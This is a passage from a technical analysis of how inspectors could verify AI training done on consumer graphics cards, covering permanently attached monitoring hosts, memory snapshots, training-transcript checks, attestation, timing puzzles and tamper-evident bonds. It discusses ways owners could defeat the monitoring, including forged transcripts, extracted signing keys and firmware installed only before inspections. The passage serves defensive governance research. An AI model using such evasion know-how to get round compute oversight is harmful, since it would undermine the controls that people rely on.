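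The weights seldom cross the link. They start out on the card or arrive once at the beginning, the card updates them in place, and they come back only when the program saves a checkpoint. At the 30 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, an RTX 5090 training a model of 2 billion parameters would process about 5,000 tokens a second, by the standard estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token. That is around 20 kilobytes of training data a second at four bytes a token. In the middle of a long run, the host might therefore send a small amount of text and receive a few error figures, while the card works on up to 32 gigabytes of numbers that the host does not receive. Snapshots are needed to record those numbers.

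Traffic between cards is more informative. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no separate high-speed connector for other GPUs, so any data a card shares with the rest of a training run, such as gradients or weight updates, has to leave through its PCIe slot. If each card has its own permanently attached host, that data also passes through the host. The host could hash a sample of it as further evidence, although with low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo, cards would exchange data infrequently.

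### Protecting an ordinary GPU from the host side

Several research groups have built systems that secure a GPU's work from the host side, without security features in the GPU. They wanted to protect a cloud customer's data and programs from a machine whose operating system might be compromised, not to monitor the GPU's owner. Monitoring would need much the same parts, though.

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system, HIX, which is designed to work with unmodified GPUs. HIX moves the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an enclave, a region of memory that Intel's SGX security feature protects from all other software on the machine. Only this "GPU enclave" can send commands to the card. The PCIe hardware blocks attempts to redirect the traffic, and data sent by direct memory access (DMA) stay encrypted outside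 the enclaves and the card. When the GPU enclave starts, it checks the card's basic firmware and resets the card to clear leftover programs. If somebody kills the enclave, no software can use the card again until the machine restarts. A permanently attached host would need a similar rule, because otherwise an owner could crash the logging software and keep using the chip without a record.

HIX changes the CPU and the PCIe controller but not the GPU, and Jang and colleagues could only emulate those changes in software. They tested the design with a GeForce GTX 580, a gaming card with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Programs from a standard benchmark suite ran about 26 per cent slower on average. The slowdown came mostly from encryption, so it depended on how much data the program moved. Adding large matrices took up to two and a half times as long, while multiplying the largest ones took 6 per cent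 longer. Training does a lot of matrix multiplication on data that stay on the card, so its slowdown would probably be towards the lower end of this range.

GEVisor, the system that Wu and colleagues built, needs no new hardware. A supervisory program of about 3,800 lines runs beneath the operating system and blocks unauthorised access to the two buffers. Its security doesn't depend on the GPU driver, which is valuable because such drivers can run to more than a million lines. On a PC with a GeForce GTX TITAN Black, image-recognition models took 13.1 per cent longer on average to run with GEVisor than in an enclave without it. By Wu and colleagues' timings, they took roughly 40 to 80 per cent longer than with no enclave.

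Both groups treat the GPU as trustworthy and exclude physical attacks. This is reasonable when the threat is malicious software in a cloud, but in the retrofit the potential cheat owns the card and can physically tamper with it. Both groups also relied on Gdev, an open-source replacement for NVIDIA's GPU software, and Jang and colleagues chose their old card because Gdev supported it. A host for the RTX 5090 would have to work with NVIDIA's current software, which would probably require NVIDIA's cooperation.

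*Graviton*, by Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, proposes building the protection into the GPU instead. The design isolates a customer's work from the driver and everything else on the host. It needs no change to the CPU, but it does need changes to the GPU's hardware, so it can't help with cards that people already own.

### Checking the program on the card

HIX and GEVisor secure the route to the card but provide little evidence about what happens once the work arrives. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) addresses part of that gap. An enclave on the host sends the GPU a small program and a challenge made of unpredictable numbers. The program computes a checksum over its own code, starting from the challenge, and returns the result. The enclave works out the right answer independently and times the reply. Ivanov and colleagues wrote the program to run as fast as possible and occupy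 the whole GPU, so any tampering should either change the checksum or delay it noticeably. If the right answer arrives in time, the host can assume that the program on the card is genuine. That program then checks the hash of the real workload, agrees a secret key with the host and starts the work.

In a retrofit, a host could use such a check to install a trustworthy snapshot program on a card that has no secret keys of its own. The card could then hash its own memory and send 32 bytes instead of 32 gigabytes. SAGE requires the verifier to be on the same machine as the GPU and to know its exact model, and a permanently attached host would guarantee both. Some of its other assumptions suit a retrofit badly. The verifier must know the card's clock speed, but gamers often overclock their cards. SAGE also depends on the driver and the rest of NVIDIA's GPU software being trustworthy. Ivanov and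 colleagues tested it on an A100, a data-centre accelerator, and had to work out the chip's undocumented instruction format themselves. Somebody would have to repeat much of that work for each generation of gaming cards.

A program that is correct at the start can still go wrong later, and Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that SAGE checks a program only when it loads. Each time the host launches a kernel, their system, developed mainly at NVIDIA, records a fingerprint of the kernel's instructions, the number of threads it will use and the place in the host program that launched it. WarpGuard also inserts small routines into the kernel that report the path execution takes. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, that normally execute the same instruction together, so one record per warp is enough.

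The launch record is close to what a mated host would need, and producing it should add little overhead because the prototype fingerprints each kernel only once. Lindenmeier and colleagues don't report that overhead separately. Tracing execution inside the kernel slows programs considerably. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots, eight image-processing models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard recorded each function that a kernel entered, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every branch. Most of the overhead came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording routines, so dedicated hardware could reduce it, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available tracing hardware of that kind.

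WarpGuard also assumes an honest operating system and driver, which a retrofit can't do. It guards against an outsider who exploits a bug in the program. Its fingerprint is a fast, non-cryptographic 64-bit hash, which is too weak against an owner who writes the programs. The prototype doesn't automatically check launches against a list of approved ones, so a person has to read the record. It also can't cover kernels that a framework generates while the program runs. This is a serious gap for AI training, since PyTorch can generate kernels this way, according to Lindenmeier and colleagues.

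### What a snapshot would cost

Copying an RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory to the host takes about half a second, because its link carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. A 4090 has less memory, but its link is half as fast, so the copy takes about three quarters of a second. With one snapshot every ten days, either copy takes less than a millionth of the card's working time. Copying only the weights would be faster, because by the 16-byte rule of thumb from the previous section, the 16-bit weights take up about an eighth of the memory that training needs, or 4 gigabytes on a full 5090.

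Shavit warns that a large run multiplies the delay, because cards working in step must all wait for the one that has stopped. His snapshot rate implies that a run on 2,100 cards would have 210 snapshots a day and lose 0.12 per cent of its time, while a run on 21,000 cards would lose 1.2 per cent. These losses look tolerable, since Shavit thinks owners would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more easily than a 20 per cent one. Low-communication training would lose less, because the other workers can carry on.

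Hashing could take longer than copying. If one CPU core hashes 2 gigabytes a second, an assumed but realistic speed, 32 gigabytes take 16 seconds. If the card also had to wait for the hashing, a synchronised run would lose about 4 per cent of its time on 2,100 cards and about a third on 21,000. The host can avoid this by copying everything into its own protected memory, releasing the card and hashing afterwards. It then needs 32 gigabytes of spare protected memory, whereas Wu and colleagues' enclaves had 128 megabytes. Newer CPUs can protect a whole virtual machine instead of a small enclave, which should remove the limit, but such a host is a fairly substantial computer, not a cheap add-on chip. Spreading the hashing over several cores would also reduce the delay.

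Storage is a minor expense. Ten years of hashes for one card take up about 12 kilobytes. The full copies, which the owner has to keep, take up 1.2 terabytes per card per year. A 90-day run on 2,100 cards would therefore need about 600 terabytes. At an assumed $20 a terabyte, that costs around $12,000, about a twentieth of the electricity bill estimated earlier for the same run.

### From a snapshot to a training transcript

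An inspector could pick one of these hashes and ask the owner to account for it. The owner supplies the stored copy inside the trusted cluster, and the Verifier confirms that it matches the hash. The owner then identifies the copy as, for example, one card's shard at step 81,300 of a particular run. The Verifier could load the last full checkpoint before that step, repeat the training from there on the recorded data, and compare the result with the copy. This comparison has to be approximate because small hardware differences make the results of otherwise identical runs diverge, and hashes won't match if even one bit differs.

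That ties the snapshot to one short stretch of the transcript, and the rest of the transcript still needs checking. That is the job of the spot checks in Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that developers could prove ownership of a model. After checking that the initial weights look random, the Verifier picks pairs of saved checkpoints $k$ steps apart. It retrains from each $W_i$ to get its own version $W'_{i+k}$, and accepts the segment if

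$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance that allows for hardware noise over $k$ steps. If an owner falsified 5 per cent of the segments and every false segment failed the test, 60 random checks would find at least one false segment with 95 per cent probability. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy only about 21 RTX 5090s for 90 days at the utilisation assumed earlier.

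Researchers have already spoofed the original version of the test, which undermines the assumption that false segments fail it. Shavit needs a stronger version, which he calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript. The protocol must nearly always accept true transcripts, the Verifier must be able to run it in a limited time $J$, and no forger should be able to defeat it reliably in less than some much larger time $F$. When he wrote, the existing methods still relied on heuristics.

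He does suggest ways to make forgery harder. Every run could be required to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed. This would stop an owner from presenting one long run as a series of short ones, each starting where the last ended. The owner could also register a hash of the settings and data before training begins, so that a forger would have to choose the false history before knowing what weights the snapshot would capture. But this doesn't obviously work for online reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes, and the previous section explained that reinforcement learning is the kind of training that best suits scattered consumer cards. Finally, the Verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger never knows all the tests the transcript must pass.

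In principle, a mated host could narrow the owner's options further. The training data pass through it at only 20 kilobytes a second in the earlier example, so the host could keep a running hash of everything the card received. A false transcript would then have to match both the snapshots and the data actually sent to the card. The hash still wouldn't prove that the card learned from all the data.

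Training on consumer cards also adds difficulties that Shavit didn't have to consider, though these too are inferences. A swarm of mixed cards produces more varied hardware noise, which may force the Verifier to accept a wider tolerance and make forgery easier. In low-communication training, the transcript has to record each worker's own data and the result of every averaging step, and with SparseLoCo it must also include the updates that each worker held back for later. Small users would have to keep records too. Shavit notes that owners would need transcripts for every run on a sampled chip, because no one can tell from a single shard whether it came from a large model or a small one. A student who fine-tunes a small model on a monitored card would therefore have to save a transcript.

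Work since 2023 has defined the remaining problems more precisely but hasn't solved them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes combining partial re-running with an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did, for example from power meters. The declared runs then have to be reproducible and add up to the estimated total, so an owner can't simply leave one out. But tests that can recognise code and data designed to fool partial re-running are still on the paper's list of future research. Another item on that list applies directly to the retrofit, because even a mated host that worked perfectly would leave it unsolved. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm what a chip's programs do and where the model is if the owner has tried to disguise them, even when the Verifier can trust the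 system software and that software has access to the chip's programs and memory.

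## What could the host prove to an inspector?

An inspector who reads a mated host's log needs to know that the approved logging program wrote it and that it covers the right card. Existing security hardware can prove the first fairly well, through the remote attestation introduced earlier. Proving that the log covers the right card is much harder, because NVIDIA doesn't appear to give its consumer GPUs any way to prove to a host what they are.

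### How attestation works

The hashing of software at startup begins with a small piece of boot code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip, where the owner can't change it. This code computes a hash of the next program, called a measurement, before handing over to it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to the logger. Software can't write a value of its choice into the protected register that collects the measurements. It can only extend the register, usually by a rule such as

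$$R_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{H}(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \mathcal{H}(\text{program}))$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A program that loads late can't remove its own measurement.

To make sure a signed report is fresh, the Verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the hardware signs the nonce together with the register's value.

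Some devices put the measurements into the certificates themselves. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how this works on BlueField-3, a processor for network cards. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the earliest updatable firmware. The next contains a hash of the firmware that runs in normal operation, and the device signs its measurements with that certificate's private key.

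Suppose a mated host loads an operating system and then version 2.1 of a logging program. The Verifier has reviewed the source code of both and calculates that the register should end at 5c91 (real values are much longer). An inspector sends the nonce 8e07. The host returns 5c91 and 8e07 with a valid signature, so the inspector accepts that version 2.1 is running. Suppose the owner then edits the logger so that it takes no snapshots at weekends. The edited program has a different hash, so the register ends at 3ab4, and the hardware will sign only the value in the register. The owner can't send last month's good report, because it contains last month's nonce. Signing a false report with a made-up key also fails, because the key has no certificate from the manufacturer.

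All this shows what the host is running now, but the log covers past months. Shavit points out that an owner could put off installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection, and suggests that chips may have to attest earlier that they have installed it. A mated host could do better with sealing, a standard technique he doesn't discuss. The hardware would release the log-signing key only while the register held an approved value, so each signed entry would be evidence that the approved logger was running at the time. If each entry also included a number from a protected counter and the hash of the previous entry, the owner couldn't delete an entry without leaving a gap.

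Attestation identifies the logger, but someone still has to establish that it works properly. Shavit also raises the possibility that the chipmaker, who writes the firmware, colludes with the Prover to hide a way of disabling the logging. A separate host has an advantage here because the Verifier could choose or commission it. Baker and colleagues compare security features inside AI chips with separate monitoring devices. They count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of the built-in features, and think separate devices could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable.

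### The gap between the host and the card

Attestation of the host covers only the host's own software, so the report in the example would be identical whether the slot held an RTX 5090, some other card, or no card. The table lists what the Verifier still needs to know about the card. It is an engineering analysis rather than a summary of any one source.

| What the Verifier needs to know | Why the host's attestation isn't enough | What would settle it |
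|---|---|---|
| The card is the genuine, registered one | A model name or serial number sent over the link is only data | A secret identity key in the GPU, with the manufacturer's certificate |
| The card runs approved firmware | The host can't measure what the card loaded when it started | Signed firmware, and a measurement signed by the GPU |
| Nobody has altered the data between card and host | The host's protection ends at its own connector | An authenticated and encrypted link |
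| The card takes work from no other machine | The host has no record of what the card does elsewhere | Exclusive attachment |

Signed firmware alone doesn't let the host verify what a GPU is running. Monfared and colleagues describe the firmware on current commercial GPUs as signed by the vendor, but the card checks the signature internally and doesn't send the host proof of the result. The vendor may also have signed several versions over the years, some with faults. To verify the firmware, the host needs the GPU to measure it and sign the measurement with the GPU's identity key, using a fresh nonce each time.

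The H100 has most of the parts in the table. Ansari describes keys that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU at manufacture, a boot process that checks the firmware's signature, and attestation reports that a TEE on the CPU verifies. In confidential computing mode, the GPU also sets up a secure session with the driver inside that TEE, and the two encrypt the data they exchange. The card can't start work until software on the host has marked it as ready. NVIDIA's attestation toolkit leaves that step to the user or to whatever program manages the machines. In a retrofit, the mated host could make that decision and prevent a card that failed its check from starting work.

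Even an H100 is not permanently tied to one host, because its owner can restart it in ordinary mode and use it without the secure session. A manufacturer could prevent this with firmware that accepts work only from one specific host. Without such firmware, a physical bond has to keep the card from working elsewhere.

The manufacturer also has a role in every check. Intel runs a separate verification service, Trust Authority, whose client software can collect evidence from an NVIDIA GPU and send it for verification. Even when the service checks the evidence itself, it relies on NVIDIA for the approved firmware values and for notice of revoked certificates. A government inspecting its own companies might accept that, but a rival government might not, because it would have to trust an American company to say which firmware and certificates are valid.

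### Which GPUs can attest

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the GPUs that the company has validated for confidential computing in packaged cloud applications: the H100, the H200, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. It lists none of NVIDIA's consumer (GeForce) cards. That omission is weaker evidence than an explicit statement that GeForce cards lack the feature, which the list doesn't include. AMD's and Intel's consumer cards would need a separate check. On the validated platforms, the host also has to be one of a few recent AMD or Intel server processors.

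Other material from NVIDIA supports this. In late 2024, a user of the company's developer forum asked which GPUs apart from the H100 could attest. The answer, in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, was that "it's effectively just Hopper", the generation that includes the H100. (SPDM is the standard a device uses to identify itself and report its measurements.) The earlier Ampere generation had a version that served mainly as a proof of concept.

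Newer data-centre chips now support attestation too. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that a single GPU of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, attests in the same way as a Hopper one, so inspectors wouldn't need new software. NVIDIA also runs Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of data-centre GPUs. An agent on the host collects measurements signed by the GPU, and NVIDIA compares them with reference values for each firmware build, daily or on demand. The service offers attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. A daily check is close to what Shavit's proposal needs to stop an owner from installing the right firmware just before a visit, but Fleet Intelligence sends the results to the owner, not to an inspector.

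The attestation toolkit has an option that works without confidential computing, on what NVIDIA calls "a supported NVIDIA GPU". The toolkit's introduction doesn't name the supported models. They could include consumer cards, but none of these documents shows that they do.

The RTX PRO 6000 is the most interesting case because it is closely related to the consumer RTX 5090. NVIDIA's documents on its consumer Blackwell cards and its professional cards list the same chip design, GB202, for the 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition. The Server Edition already has a confidential mode, in which one GPU is assigned to one protected virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing company, expects the Workstation Edition to gain support as well.

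So the RTX 5090 may already contain much of the necessary circuitry, and may differ from its professional relatives in its keys, its firmware or NVIDIA's decision about which products to support. That is an inference, but it matters for the retrofit because NVIDIA might be able to add attestation with a firmware update if the cards already hold identity keys. If the factory never installed the keys, an update can't provide the same assurance, because nobody would have recorded which key belonged to which chip before the cards were sold. A shared architecture also doesn't guarantee support. NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer, the DGX Spark, has a Blackwell GPU too, but it can't do confidential computing, according to an answer in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

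| GPU or system | Confidential computing | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | Yes, for one GPU or several | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Expected, according to Super Protocol | Yes, through Fleet Intelligence |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Yes, for one GPU | Yes, in confidential mode |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | Expected, according to Super Protocol | No support found |
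| DGX Spark | No | No support found |
| RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | Not on NVIDIA's list | No support found |

Support for only one GPU at a time would be a serious drawback in a data centre, but not for a mated host, which has only one card. The type of CPU could be a bigger obstacle. If NVIDIA extended its present arrangement to gaming cards unchanged, each card would need its own server processor, making the retrofit expensive.

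### Testing a card that can't attest

Even without help from the card, a host can give it work and time the answers. SAGE, described in the previous section, uses timing to check that a particular program is running on a GPU. Monfared and colleagues use timing to estimate how busy the GPU is.

Monfared and colleagues describe four cases. A sealed mated host fits their "trusted host, untrusted GPU" case. In the worst case, a cheat may control both the host and the GPU. In another, the host has a trusted execution environment (TEE) that can create challenges and record the answers, but the rest of the machine is suspect. A logger that shared the PC's main processor with the owner's programs would be closer to this case. In the last, confidential computing mode gives the host and the GPU a secure channel, though Monfared and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee control of the firmware or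 an account of how much computing the GPU did.

All four measurements compare the card's response with that expected from an idle card of the same model, but each occupies a different part of the GPU.

The parallel puzzle borrows from cryptocurrency mining. The host sends a random number, and the GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target. It can only guess, so it tries many inputs at once, using a hash function that also needs a lot of memory. If each guess succeeds with probability $p$ and the card makes $r$ guesses a second, the average time to a solution is

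$$\bar{t} = \frac{1}{p\,r}$$

A card that spends half its computing power on other work guesses half as fast, so it takes twice as long on average to solve a puzzle. Individual times vary widely because each guess succeeds or fails by chance. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average, so the host needs to time about 100 puzzles to estimate the average to within 10 per cent. Monfared and colleagues timed 300 solutions on an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU, in each of three conditions: with nothing else running, with a language model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory, and with one that used about 9. The smaller model slowed the solutions moderately, and the larger one slowed them more.

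The sequential puzzle removes most of the luck. The GPU starts from a number $x$ and squares it $T$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N$:

$$y = x^{2^T} \bmod N$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't shorten a single puzzle. The host sends many puzzles together to fill the GPU. With 256 puzzles at once on the T4, the times clustered much more tightly than those of the parallel puzzle and grew almost in proportion to $T$. The squaring runs on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, so it mainly reveals other programs that use the same units. AI models do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices.

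Matrix multiplication tests those circuits directly. On an H100, Monfared and colleagues set puzzles in which the GPU multiplied square matrices with 32,768 rows. The puzzles took longer when a larger language model was running at the same time. The host can check the answer without repeating the multiplication. To test whether $AB = C$, it picks a random vector $v$ and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. A wrong answer passes one such comparison with a probability of at most 1/2, so it passes the five that Monfared and colleagues used with a probability of at most 1/32. For matrices of this size, the five comparisons take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic that the multiplication does (own calculation), so an ordinary CPU could manage them.

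The memory residency test checks whether a large block of data is still in the GPU's own memory. The host fills part of that memory with random data that the GPU can't compress. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a nonce, and the GPU has to hash the block in an order that depends on the nonce. If the owner has moved the block to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower link. Monfared and colleagues put a 60-gigabyte block on an H100 and ran 550 tests. The answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in main memory. Running a 72-billion-parameter model at the same time forced part of the block out of the GPU's memory and caused a detectable delay.

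The residency test hardly affected power use or the speed of the models, because the GPU does no work for it between challenges. But the block permanently takes up most of the memory. The three puzzles, which run continuously, used memory too and raised power consumption. Monfared and colleagues report that the parallel and sequential puzzles also noticeably slowed the models. An owner who had bought a card for its speed would resent the slowdown, which would be a large sacrifice for a rough figure.

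A mated host might use the residency test only on cards whose owners say they aren't training anything. A 24-gigabyte block on an RTX 5090 would leave 8 gigabytes free, enough for many games. By the 16-byte rule of thumb, that is also enough to train a model of about half a billion parameters in the ordinary way, a quarter of the size the full card could handle. Reading the block takes at least 13 milliseconds from the card's own memory and at least 375 milliseconds over its link to the host (arithmetic from NVIDIA's specifications), so the difference should be easy to measure. A host that controlled the card's only connection would also record the block crossing it.

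Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators, not cryptographic proof. A slow answer shows that something else was using the GPU, but that could be a game, a film render or a training run. They haven't set a formal threshold for how slow an answer must be to count as suspicious, or measured how often the tests would flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one. They also didn't test a consumer card.

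The missing error rates matter because the tests are so frequent. In the residency trials, each test came after a random wait of up to two minutes, so a card would face about 525,000 tests a year. If one in 10,000 gave a false alarm, an honest owner's card would trigger about 53 false alarms a year. The host would have to combine many results before anyone acted on them.

The method also provides little evidence of which card is responding. Monfared and colleagues suggest a fingerprint based on the tiny rounding differences between GPU models. These differences are stable, but every card of the same model shares them, so a host could detect an RTX 4090 swapped in for a 5090 but not one 5090 swapped for another. Monfared and colleagues don't claim that the fingerprint securely binds a card to a host.

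### When the owner has the hardware

Any security feature in the host or the card would have to withstand an owner who can keep the equipment for years and take it apart in private. Commercial TEEs aren't designed for this. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from what its confidential computing mode is meant to resist. That mode, like HIX and GEVisor, was built for the cloud rather than for equipment whose owner is under inspection.

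TEEs have a poor record even against attackers who never touch the machine. Ansari calls the history of Intel's SGX cautionary because researchers have repeatedly found serious weaknesses in it. HIX, the system described earlier for protecting ordinary GPUs, depends on SGX. Researchers have also broken AMD's equivalent of SGX. TEE.fail (2025), the latest result that Monfared and colleagues cite, used physical access to break commercial TEEs at low cost.

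Ansari also warns that security that holds up in a data centre may not carry over to devices in the field, which matters if the mated host is a small, cheap computer. Researchers keep finding flaws in the TEEs of small embedded processors. Some of the cryptography is also fixed in the hardware, and a graphics card can easily stay in use for ten years. If the cryptography becomes obsolete in that time, the device has to be replaced.

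An owner who extracted the host's signing key could forge a log with no gaps and a valid signature, and nobody could detect the forgery from the log alone. If every host has its own key, this ruins the evidence from only one card, and the Verifier can cancel the key once the extraction is discovered. If a whole product line shares a key, extracting it would cast doubt on the logs from every card in the line.

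Shavit replies that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. He expects remote attestation to deter most owners and relies on inspection visits to catch the determined ones. He argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Since a large training run needs many chips, the owner would have to tamper with all of them without leaving a mark on any that the inspector might pick.

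Ansari reaches the same conclusion and compares the standard to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to detect diversion of nuclear material but doesn't claim to make it impossible. The argument seems right for a large, declared collection of cards. It assumes that attacks leave traces where inspectors look, but an attack on the parts around a chip might leave the chip itself unmarked. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the host, the card, the memory and everything that connects them.

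Inspectors also have to rely more on physical inspection for a gaming card than for an H100. They can verify an H100's identity using a key that NVIDIA put in the chip. For an RTX 5090, as far as NVIDIA's documents show, they have to use the markings on the chip and the condition of the bond to check that it is the registered card and that it hasn't spent the past few months connected to another machine.

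## What would make the pairing permanent?

Inspectors of gaming cards would have to rely heavily on the bond between card and host, but Shavit doesn't specify how to design that bond. The main options are a cryptographic lock, a sealed enclosure, solder, and a single chip package. For cards that people already own, a sealed enclosure looks the most practical, because it doesn't need the manufacturer's help and shows damage if someone opens it. But it is awkward for a card that runs hot and that the owner expects to clean, repair and eventually sell.

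### Four kinds of bond

With cryptographic pairing, the GPU works only with a host that holds one particular secret key. When a technician pairs the two, the card permanently stores the host's public key, which lets the card check the host's signatures but not produce them. Each time the computer starts, the card sends the host a fresh random number, the host signs it, and the card's firmware checks the signature before accepting any work.

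The host would have to prove its identity to the card, which is the reverse of attestation, so the card doesn't need a secret key of its own, which the RTX 5090 may lack. It does need firmware to check the host, storage that the owner can't rewrite, and protection against firmware downgrades. The check has to cover the whole session, because a check at startup shows only that the right host was present then. NVIDIA would have to write and sign the firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access can sometimes defeat the mechanism that keeps unsigned firmware off a chip, so a determined owner might remove the lock and leave little trace.

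Data centres are adopting encrypted links for reasons other than pairing. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which protects the data but doesn't tie a GPU to one host for life. Strong protection for the GPU could even interfere with monitoring by a mated host. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect a model even when the host is compromised, by decrypting data only inside the accelerator and encrypting it again before the host can reach it. A mated host couldn't take a useful memory snapshot from such a chip unless the chip's designer made an exception for that host.

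A sealed enclosure is a case around the card, the host and the connection between them. If the card can't encrypt that connection, the case has to protect it. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a similar design in the nShield Edge, a small device for storing cryptographic keys. Its inner module is set in hard epoxy resin inside an outer case. The epoxy would show signs of tampering, but the case hides it, so inspectors have to rely on a seal on the case. A graphics card's cooler would similarly hide much of the board.

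The GPU and the host could be soldered to one circuit board. A workshop could do this with a card already sold by moving its GPU chip to a new board, as workshops in China have done with RTX 4090s to double their memory. But solder is a weak bond, because a skilled technician can remove a chip and reuse it, as those workshops do.

The last option is to put the host and the GPU in one package, as two chips under one lid or as a single piece of silicon. The PlayStation 5 has its CPU and GPU on one chip, and NVIDIA's DGX Spark has them in one package. Separating the CPU from the GPU would probably destroy both. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker would find it much harder to alter signals that never leave the chip. However, a host that can't be separated may still not be trustworthy. The DGX Spark, for example, doesn't support confidential computing.

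The table compares the four bonds. It is an engineering analysis, and no single source makes the whole comparison.

| Bond | Could it go on a card already sold? | What would separation do? | What must the GPU already support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic pairing | Only with new firmware from the manufacturer | Stop the card working with other hosts, but leave no mark | Signed firmware, permanent storage for the host's key, and a block on older firmware |
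| Sealed enclosure | Yes | Leave visible damage, and with a tamper response also erase keys or disable the card | Nothing, if a seal is enough |
| Soldering to one board | Yes, in a specialist workshop | Leave traces of heat and solder, but probably not disable the GPU | Nothing |
| One package | No | Probably destroy both parts | A new chip design |

If NVIDIA cooperated, combining a sealed enclosure with cryptographic pairing would be stronger than using either alone, because an owner who opened the case without leaving a mark would still have a card locked to its host CPU.

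### The closest developed design

Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG is the closest thing to a detailed design for a mated host. They keep its monitoring processor, which they call the "guarantee processor", separate from the enclosure so that different parties can design and make the two.

After checking the accelerator's work, the guarantee processor signs a certificate stating the result, so sensitive details don't have to leave the device. Because the processor is small and contains no trade secrets about the accelerator, its makers could publish the design, and outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

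Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be able to spot-check results by repeating the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell data-centre chip. The RTX 5090 has 170 such units. By the same standard, its host would need to match one of them, which works out to about 1.2 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A good desktop CPU could probably manage that, but a tiny security chip couldn't.

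In the "interlock" version, the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, so it can record or block whatever crosses that path. Petrie and Aarne see the main advantage as having less need to understand or trust the accelerator's internals. This should make the design easier to adapt to new chips.

The traffic alone doesn't show what is in the accelerator's memory. The interlock could read the memory directly and recompute a sample of the values, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to falsify such readings. They leave open how much inspectors could trust the readings.

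They think that third parties could retrofit data-centre hardware with both the processor and a tamper-evident enclosure. The processor could go in the places mentioned earlier, or it could replace the module that manages the server. A retrofit could also add a circuit that destroys the chip with a stored electrical charge. Adding this circuit would not require changing the chip.

For the processor, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network controller, because it already sits on the data path and some data-centre operators fit their own versions. A gaming card has no network controller. Its main data path is the PCIe slot, which on an RTX 5090 carries about 512 gigabits a second in each direction. Petrie and Aarne cite a network controller that handles 800 gigabits a second, so fast enough chips already exist.

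A mated host between the card and the rest of the PC would therefore function as an interlock, which makes Shavit's brief suggestion look more plausible. This inference has two complications. Gaming cards have display connectors as well as the slot, so the host would have to cover those too. NVIDIA officially lets other companies' devices access GPU memory directly on its professional and data-centre products, but not on GeForce cards.

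### When a broken seal is enough

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, and a tamper-responding one also erases its keys or disables the card. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what an accelerator has done, provided that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. Guarantees about how an accelerator will be used in the future require tamper response.

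The reason is that some owners may stop caring whether they look compliant. Suppose inspectors visit once a year, and the day after a visit an owner openly breaks the seals on 2,100 RTX 5090s. By the earlier estimate, those cards could complete four 90-day runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before the next visit. Verification would have worked, since the inspectors would know that the owner had broken the agreement, but a limit on training would have failed because the models would already exist.

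In Shavit's proposal, the Prover wants to look compliant and the host only keeps a log, so tamper evidence would suit it. A government that wanted the host to block certain training runs would need a tamper response.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the fullest version of flexHEG, in which tampering erases all secrets, including the key that signs certificates. Tampering can also blow many microscopic fuses in the AI chip. The detection circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A retrofit can't use such fuses unless the chip's designer has already included them, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a stored electrical charge for existing chips.

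The sensors need a battery to keep working while the power is off. This is inconvenient for gaming cards, which may spend months in a warehouse or a drawer. If the battery ran out, the host would have to either treat the gap as possible tampering or allow a period without monitoring.

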